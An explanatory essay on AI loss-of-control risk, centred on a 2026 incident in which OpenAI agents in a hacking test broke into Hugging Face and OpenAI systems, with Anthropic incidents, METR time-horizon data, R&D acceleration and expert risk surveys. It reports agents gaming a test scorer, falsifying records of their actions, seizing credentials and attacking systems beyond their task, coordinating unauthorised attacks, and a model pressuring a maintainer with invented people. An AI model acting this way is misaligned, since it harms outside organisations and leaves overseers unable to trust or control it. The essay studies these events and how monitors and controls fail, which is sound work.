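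By 4 July the agents were using the server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and the hacking tests resumed. Agents started a new message board on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Agents also attacked OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of computers that supported its research.

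METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board in less than a week. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company the next day to find out whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity. A day later, OpenAI's investigators found that the company's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced this on 21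 July.

The damage was small. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently all related to hacking tests, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. The Debrief reported that they also got into some internal data and obtained several credentials, but that Hugging Face found no sign they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

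Stix and colleagues wouldn't count the incident as loss of control, because the damage was far below their threshold. It is harder to classify under the UN panel's definition, which depends on whether people can control the system, not on the damage. OpenAI's staff began stopping the agents on the day of the alert, but for weeks before that they hadn't known the agents needed to be stopped.

### What the agents were trying to do

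The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a security flaw that it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

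According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI said at first that its models had gone to "extreme lengths" to get the test's solution. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got the flag.

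Some agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. They succeeded at least once in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

All this effort was pointless. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

Agents divided the work among themselves, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might help the group. This fits the thesis of instrumental convergence, since access is useful for almost any task. Some agents ran experiments on the scorer that risked ending their own attempts. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* calls this the most unsettling part of the incident, but warns against attributing loyalty or fear of death to the agents. One agent reasoned that it had little left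 to lose, which makes sense if its task was impossible.

Other agents refused to join. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical". A different agent hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, but it took another agent's "GO" on the board as permission and went ahead. So at least some of the misbehaviour spread from agent to agent, and testing each agent alone might not have revealed it.

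### Poor security, a bad goal or both

Many security specialists think OpenAI simply failed to take basic precautions. Recorded Future points out that the agents mostly used techniques already known from human attacks. OpenAI's own findings support the specialists' view. The company had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors.

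Many AI safety researchers are more worried about why the agents attacked anyone at all. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT, thinks the incident unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says two main things were missing: the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. Those two things are much of what makes a takeover frightening, so the incident resembled one more in the agents' methods than in their aims.

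The best evidence that something was wrong with the agents' goals comes from their training. OpenAI found that, during one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the hacking tests. If so, OpenAI had accidentally taught the agents to cheat.

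The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts both explanations. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief, says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic security. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

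This is the most convincing reading, because poor security explains only how the agents got out. Their training helps explain why they tried.

The panel also argues that misalignment is harder to fix than incompetence, because better planning and problem-solving make an incompetent system safer but can make a misaligned one more dangerous. Common Dreams quotes this reasoning in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The incident fits the argument only partly. More competent agents might have discovered that the scorer didn't check their methods, which would have left them no reason to attack Hugging Face. But they would still have cheated, and OpenAI might never have found out.

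### The panel's three conditions

Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said three conditions that could lead people to lose control of AI were all present in a real system this summer: the agents had a misaligned goal, they were capable of pursuing it, and their environment let them. The *International AI Safety Report* had listed similar conditions in February.

The agents had a misaligned goal because OpenAI had asked them to exploit particular programs, and they tried to fool the scorer instead. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then joined in, so ignorance doesn't fully excuse them. But they wanted to pass the test, which was close to the goal they had been given. That explains what they did without anything like the alien desires that Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

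The AI agents' abilities were impressive but uneven. They broke into a technology company, found previously unknown flaws, kept working for days, and achieved things together that none could have achieved alone. But they also got in one another's way, crashed a server they depended on, and couldn't cover their tracks, leaving tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read.

The environment was the easiest of the three for OpenAI to change. Agents it meant to keep apart shared a server, which gave them a route to the internet. Nobody was monitoring their reasoning, and early warnings didn't reach the right people. The panel found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

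If any one of these conditions had been missing, the attack would probably have failed or never begun. Companies can therefore help prevent similar attacks by improving their security, without first solving alignment. The panel doubts that this will always be enough, because future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them.

When OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, it found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. But a low rate for each agent may not protect a company that runs huge numbers of them. If 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of starting an attack, about 200 would do so. If the chance fell to 0.01%, the average would be two, but there would still be an 86% chance of at least one attack.

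If agents can copy one another, many may break into a system after only one finds a way in. In July 2026, hundreds of agents were using one agent's way into Hugging Face within hours. Preventing agents from communicating without permission may therefore matter as much as making each agent behave better.

### Why the incident is hard to generalise from

OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given them weaker safeguards than its public products have, and let some of them reason for far longer than its customers can. Many had tasks they couldn't complete, and they rarely gave up. An agent doing ordinary work, such as booking meetings, doesn't operate under these conditions. But developers will keep creating them in tests of more capable models, because they need to know how dangerous a model is before they release it.

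The outside investigation was also limited. Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so they didn't examine the trouble during training in May and June or the later attack on OpenAI's own computers. For those events, the public has to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it chose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had already noted that METR would answer specific questions rather than look for every root cause.

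METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says it noted any important removals in the report. The investigators had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. They also admit that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some editorial decisions.

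Forlini reports that OpenAI hasn't published the exact instructions it gave the agents. This matters because an agent that ignores a clear order to stay off other companies' systems is more worrying than one that nobody warned. The agents' written doubts show that some recognised a boundary, but outsiders can't judge how clearly OpenAI had stated it.

The UN panel relied on the companies' disclosures, METR's report and wider research rather than investigating these gaps itself. Its brief contains no recommendations and no estimate of how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel doesn't treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. It points out that people stopped these agents but might not be able to stop more capable ones. OpenAI's failure to prevent this attack also doesn't prove that a more careful company would fail.

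### Incidents at other companies

Similar incidents elsewhere make it harder to dismiss the attack as one company's blunder, but most lack its most alarming features. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. In July, the company judged this to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

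By 9 September Anthropic had found a fourth case and changed its mind. It now thought the models had been misaligned in two ways: they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and they had pursued their tasks recklessly.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that everything was a simulation. But when researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, it behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain what it did.

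Another of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. The same model continued in most replays, so the stop is less reassuring than it looked in July.

Anthropic found no agents working together, no attempts to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task. Its cases therefore support the claim that agents can do real harm by pursuing a task too single-mindedly, but not the more worrying claim that agents commonly form groups and deceive the people who test them.

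The incidents cast doubt on whether monitoring a model's reasoning is an adequate safeguard. Anthropic tested new monitors that do this and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because, like the model, they treated it as a simulation. OpenAI's monitors might have caught its own agents, which wrote openly about what they were doing, but such monitoring would be less reliable if other models' reasoning disclosed less.

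Mythos 5 also attacked a real software project on GitHub during a July test by the UK AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model often carried on even when researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. In replays from one point in the transcript, it began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

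Differences that large suggest that more capable models don't inevitably behave this way. In a separate simulation of a misconfigured test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing that the situation was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real target.

OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) records that OpenAI's agents also posted more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site, and that the EU is investigating. The agents' unauthorised communication therefore went beyond OpenAI's own server. Because this discovery involves the same company, it adds less evidence of a general threat from autonomous AI than a similar discovery at another company would.

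METR (2026) provided some contrary evidence on 31 August, when it announced that an initial scan of its own tests had found no sign of agents hacking outsiders. But an initial scan can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. The UN panel observes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, and for now outsiders learn about most incidents only if a company searches its own records and publishes the results.

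## Whether AI systems could escape human control, and how soon

OpenAI stopped its agents once it noticed in July 2026 that they had broken out. An AI system with the wrong goal could do far more damage if it kept people from noticing, or kept running despite attempts to shut it down. AI systems already have some of the abilities needed to do this, but are still weak in others.

### What an AI system would need

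Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an AI system to threaten humanity by acting on its own: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. The events of 2026 show roughly how far each condition has been met.

- Capability is well advanced in hacking, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.
- Autonomy has grown quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues still listed recovering from basic errors in longer pieces of work as a weakness of leading systems. By July, OpenAI's agents could keep working for days.
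- Agents have already gained access that nobody meant to give them.
- Persistence means staying in operation when people try to shut a system down, and OpenAI's agents failed at it.
- Strategic competence is still poor, since the agents attacked Hugging Face for nothing and left plenty of evidence.
- Safeguards were weak in July, and monitoring is becoming less dependable as models improve. Recent models are also better at telling tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because a scenario looks fake, as Girit, Hariharan and Shor report in METR's *Notes*.

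Weakness in one ability can offset much of an agent's strength in another. For example, people will probably catch an agent that hacks brilliantly but leaves a trail. However, an agent doesn't have to outdo people at everything to be hard to control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that more limited systems can also be hard to control if companies run them in large numbers or connect them to important decisions.

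### Extinction would take much more

Extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment are different outcomes, and Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each.

Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate overheating of the planet in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nuclear war looked the least likely to do so, because people are so numerous and widely spread that even a war using every existing warhead would probably leave survivors.

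They couldn't rule out extinction by disease or by overheating the planet. Killing everyone with a disease would be very difficult, because one that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places, and an AI system would have to reach them too. To overheat the planet, it would need factories producing huge quantities of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. In either case, it would have to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary equipment, deceive or persuade people into helping, and keep itself running once nobody was left to maintain its computers.

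These requirements are hard to meet, and building factories would give people time to notice. The study is a good reason to doubt that a loss of control would quickly lead to extinction. It is much less reassuring about disempowerment, since an AI system seeking power could leave people alive to maintain the computers.

### How METR measures progress

The best-known measure of AI agents' progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times paid professionals with about five years' experience as they attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get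 longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of four hours. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about an hour and 40 minutes.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). OpenAI's o3 then had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By May 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

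METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

Sixteen hours, or two working days, is a cautious starting point for a projection. A month's work is about 160 hours, ten times as much, and a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. Counting from May 2026, agents would reach a month's work in about 13 months (June 2027) if each doubling takes four months, or about 23 months (April 2028) if each takes seven.

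This calculation assumes that the trend continues. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, so no one can tell from the figures so far when a slowdown might come.

### What a time horizon leaves out

The measure describes how difficult a task is, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would.

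Even an AI agent with a month-long time horizon would fail half the time on tasks that take a person a month. Failure matters more in an escape than in ordinary programming, because one visible mistake could alert the people in charge. An agent also can't always make up for failures by trying again. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

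METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most work, and results that software can check. The people METR times are new to the project, so an experienced employee might finish much faster. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in one popular benchmark.

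Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time-horizon chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. His best evidence comes from *Research acceleration*, in which OpenAI estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help. By October 2026, they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. An agent that fails at more than half of such short tasks is far from doing two days' work reliably.

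Naam is right about agents' level of performance, but OpenAI's figures don't clearly show slow growth. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. Doing better on tasks twice as long after seven months is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam finds much slower growth if agents have to succeed 80% of the time, which may be the better standard for an agent that has to avoid mistakes.

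AI systems also fall short on judgement. In METR's November update, models tried to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on programming by letting it try repeatedly and checking the results automatically, but training one to choose a promising research direction is much harder. Taking control from people would also depend on judgement, and an AI system would have few chances to practise.

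Nobody in METR's tasks tries to stop the agent, either. In a real escape, people would change passwords, disconnect machines and call the police. A time horizon can't show how well an agent would cope with that.

The way METR measures task length makes agents look weaker than they are. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could split them up. But hundreds of agents split up the attack on Hugging Face this way. A group of agents could carry out a project too long for any one of them if they can divide it into short pieces.

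### Could AI improve AI faster and faster?

If AI speeds up its own development, extending the trend would give too late a date. A better model would help researchers build the next one sooner, and that one would help even more. Whether progress accelerates this way depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose it takes 12 months to build a new model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If each model needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the time to build one falls from 12 months to nine, then to under seven, then to about five. If each needs three times as much, the time rises from 12 months to 18, then to 27. Progress accelerates only in the first case, even though AI doubles the speed of research in both.

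The usual objection to rapid acceleration is that some parts of AI research would stay slow. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and they have to wait for results and decide what to try next. If programming took up half of research time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast. People who expect rapid acceleration reply that AI will take over the other parts too, and will find ways to learn more from each experiment.

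A new method can speed up AI progress without starting a self-reinforcing cycle. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

AI companies alone hold most of the data needed to settle this. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine some of its data, including results from unreleased models, and interview about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

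The main published evidence that AI progress has accelerated is an index that combines scores on many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated very roughly that AI was responsible for 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

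Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR gave these answers very little weight. But they are compatible with the company as a whole going about twice as fast, which would happen if AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged.

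The estimate of a doubling could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would hold progress back over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

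Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the cuts. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable worry, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about a question that affects everyone.

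### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in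 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic might well have crossed the threshold by July.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. In a report published a day earlier, it had said that it did not believe its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds less to METR's measurements than it seems to, but it shows that Anthropic takes the prospect of rapid acceleration seriously enough to apply its own rules.

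### How soon?

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks it less likely than not that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027, but he wouldn't be greatly surprised if it did.

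Forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simple model that predicted near-complete automation of AI research by around 2032. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% this year. METR's estimate was much higher.

Forecasters who recently underestimated the pace of AI progress may now overcorrect. Cotra calls her own extrapolation naive, and it projects a process that nobody has observed for long. One year in which progress doubled in speed is consistent with the shrinking waits in the example above, but also with a boost that slower parts of research soon limit. METR's evidence suggests that a very rapid acceleration in 2027 is a real possibility, but no one can yet say with confidence how likely it is.

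Faster AI research wouldn't mean an immediate escape. A superintelligence that existed only inside a company would still need access to computers and a way to keep running on them, and slow adoption could delay its spread through the economy. But the company would probably run it on thousands of its own computers and use it to write the software that secures them.

### Why a reassurance based on weakness expires

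In October 2026, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. In November, it also agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research.

These are the most careful outside judgements available about one leading company, and they count against the idea that the models of mid-2026 were close to taking over. But even if they were right about those models, developers can't rely on them to justify weak safeguards for later ones, because AI models are becoming more capable.

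Sienicki and Sienicki note that capability can grow faster than control without control failing, because the safeguards may have started with a wide margin. But METR's agreement depended largely on the models' limits, so each improvement in the models reduces that margin.

METR's work inside Anthropic took 11 weeks, during which the company finished training two more models. If progress is now twice as fast as it was, a three-month-old judgement is as outdated as a six-month-old one used to be. As its models improve, Anthropic will need much better evidence to keep claiming that the risk is low, either about the goals the models pursue or about whether its safeguards would stop a model that tried to get past them.

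## How much evidence should be required before governments act

Governments that wait for clearer proof of danger may get it only once AI systems are able to cause a catastrophe, but if they act on every alarming forecast, they will spend resources guarding against things that never happen. How much evidence they should require depends partly on the measure they are considering, since a duty to report incidents needs much less evidence than a ban.

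### What each kind of evidence can support

Incidents are the hardest evidence to dispute. It has been clear since July 2026, for example, that AI agents can break out of a test and attack a company. But an incident can't show that the next one will be worse, or how often agents misbehave, because companies discover and report only some cases.

Experiments rank just below incidents as evidence. They are better for finding causes, because researchers can change one sentence in an agent's instructions and see whether its behaviour changes. But they are less realistic, so the agent may behave differently outside the experiment.

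Trends such as the growth in METR's time horizon are a reasonable guide to what agents will soon be able to do, but not to what they will try to do. Theory can show what follows from an assumption, but not whether the assumption is true. The power-seeking theorems, for example, assume that agents have random goals and do not establish whether real agents do.

Expert opinion ranks lower because experts base it largely on the other kinds of evidence. If a researcher raises her estimate of the danger after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, anyone who counts both the attack and her new estimate has counted the attack twice. Her opinion adds information only if she knows or notices things that are missing from the published evidence.

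Analogies are the weakest kind of evidence, since almost anyone can find one that supports their position. Comparing AI training to evolution or to raising a child doesn't establish what training does. Analogies are still useful for coming up with hypotheses to test.

The best evidence concerns the mildest harm. Incidents and experiments show agents breaking into computers and misleading the people who test them. Nobody has observed an AI system taking permanent control, so the case for that danger depends on trends, theory, opinion and analogy. A minister can cite what happened in July to support stricter security for AI tests, but would have to rely much more on what people expect to support a ban on superintelligence.

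### What researchers and forecasters expected in 2022 and 2023

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each researcher got one of three versions of the question at random, with these median (middle) answers:

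- Future AI advances cause the disaster, with no deadline: 5%.
- People's inability to control advanced AI causes it: 10%.
- Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years: 5%.

The answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could end human power, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

The researchers' dates were just as inconsistent. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they put the date at 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks.

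The people most worried about AI may have been the keenest to answer the survey, but they probably didn't produce its result. Katja Grace, who led the survey for the research group AI Impacts, defends it in the group's *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 15% of the people invited took part, which is respectable for such a large survey. Researchers who had hardly ever thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. That makes bias towards worried respondents less likely, but it also makes it odd to treat 5% as expert knowledge.

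Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they are valuable mainly because they disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. The survey data support this modest use well.

The largest comparison between experts and practised forecasters took place a year earlier. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions about many subjects. One question was how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, as Grace and colleagues report, and the AI experts' was 3%, about eight times as high.

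The participants had four months to discuss their reasons and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither side persuaded the other much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later had 22 people who disagreed about AI work through the question together. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

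### The newer estimates

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to estimate probabilities. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. About 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

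This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey. A homeowner may think there is a 5% chance that a flood will one day destroy her house and still worry most about the mortgage. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that asking for a probability hides what researchers care about, but asking for a single worry doesn't show how many of them also take a less pressing danger seriously. Only about 4% of the people they invited gave usable answers, so their results may also be less representative.

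The most useful recent forecasts give separate estimates for different speeds of AI development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that, by 2100, AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put that chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

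Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the faster scenario has a one-in-four chance should put the risk at 4%. If she later puts that chance at three in four, her estimate of the risk should double to 8%. Evidence about the speed of AI progress should therefore change estimates of the risk, even if nobody learns anything new about how AI systems behave.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The two groups nearly agreed on this, though they had differed widely about extinction in 2022. The survey closed on 10 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

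A survey's average estimate of existential risk from AI may partly reflect who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% beforehand, on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, in which researchers had averaged 16.2%. The study gives one likely reason for the gap: people who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction aren't typical.

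*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the same survey question. Language models learn from what people have written, so their agreement is more like a restatement of human opinion than the judgment of 241 additional experts.

### Why the estimates differ, and who has been right

Estimates differ partly because people are asked about different events, such as extinction, permanent disempowerment or the death of a tenth of humanity. The last would leave survivors who could rebuild. The format of the answer can matter even more. In an experiment that AI Impacts discusses, researchers told people the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The answers fell nearly a million-fold. AI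 Impacts points out that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that people who have thought hard about AI give similar or slightly higher estimates than others. Even so, governments should be wary of basing policy on the difference between 2% and 4%.

The rest of the disagreement is about how the world works. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Of the basic disagreements about existential risk, 40% were about cause and effect, 26% about what will happen, 19% about current facts and 11% about values.

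The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for defences to keep up, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks people would get no second chance after a failure. Both consider extinction unacceptable. Podcast guests like these are an odd sample, but it is encouraging that they disagree mainly about causes and forecasts, because evidence can change people's minds about those more easily than about values.

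So far there is little record to show whose forecasts deserve trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, and the experts gave 24.6%. For instance, the superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

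The same thing happened this year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted in spring that by the end of December the best model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

Across all the questions with known outcomes, including those on energy and weapons, the more worried and less worried experts were about equally accurate. This record therefore doesn't show that the more worried experts are right about the danger. People who forecast well in the short term were no more or less worried about catastrophe than people who forecast badly. Individual forecasters also did worse than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, which is one reason to rank trends above opinion.

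### Can anyone test the threat claim?

The investor Marc Andreessen objects that the fear of AI isn't scientific. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He complains that people who warn of disaster mostly just reply that he can't prove it won't happen.

His objection is a good one when someone argues that a well-behaved AI may be hiding its true goals. It is much less convincing against the threat claim as a whole, since people can test several parts of it:

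- Researchers could give agents year-long projects and order them to stop halfway. If the agents reliably obeyed, instrumental convergence would look like a weaker guide to real systems.
- Developers could train a model to behave well in some situations and test it in very different ones. Repeated success would undermine the premise that they can't shape a model's goals.
- METR can keep measuring time horizons. If they stopped growing for several years, the danger would be further away than many people fear.

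Nobody can safely test whether a system able to overpower everyone would do it, so that part of the claim has to rest on indirect evidence. Similarly, engineers can measure cracks and water pressure in a dam above a town, but they can't find its limit by filling the reservoir until the dam bursts.

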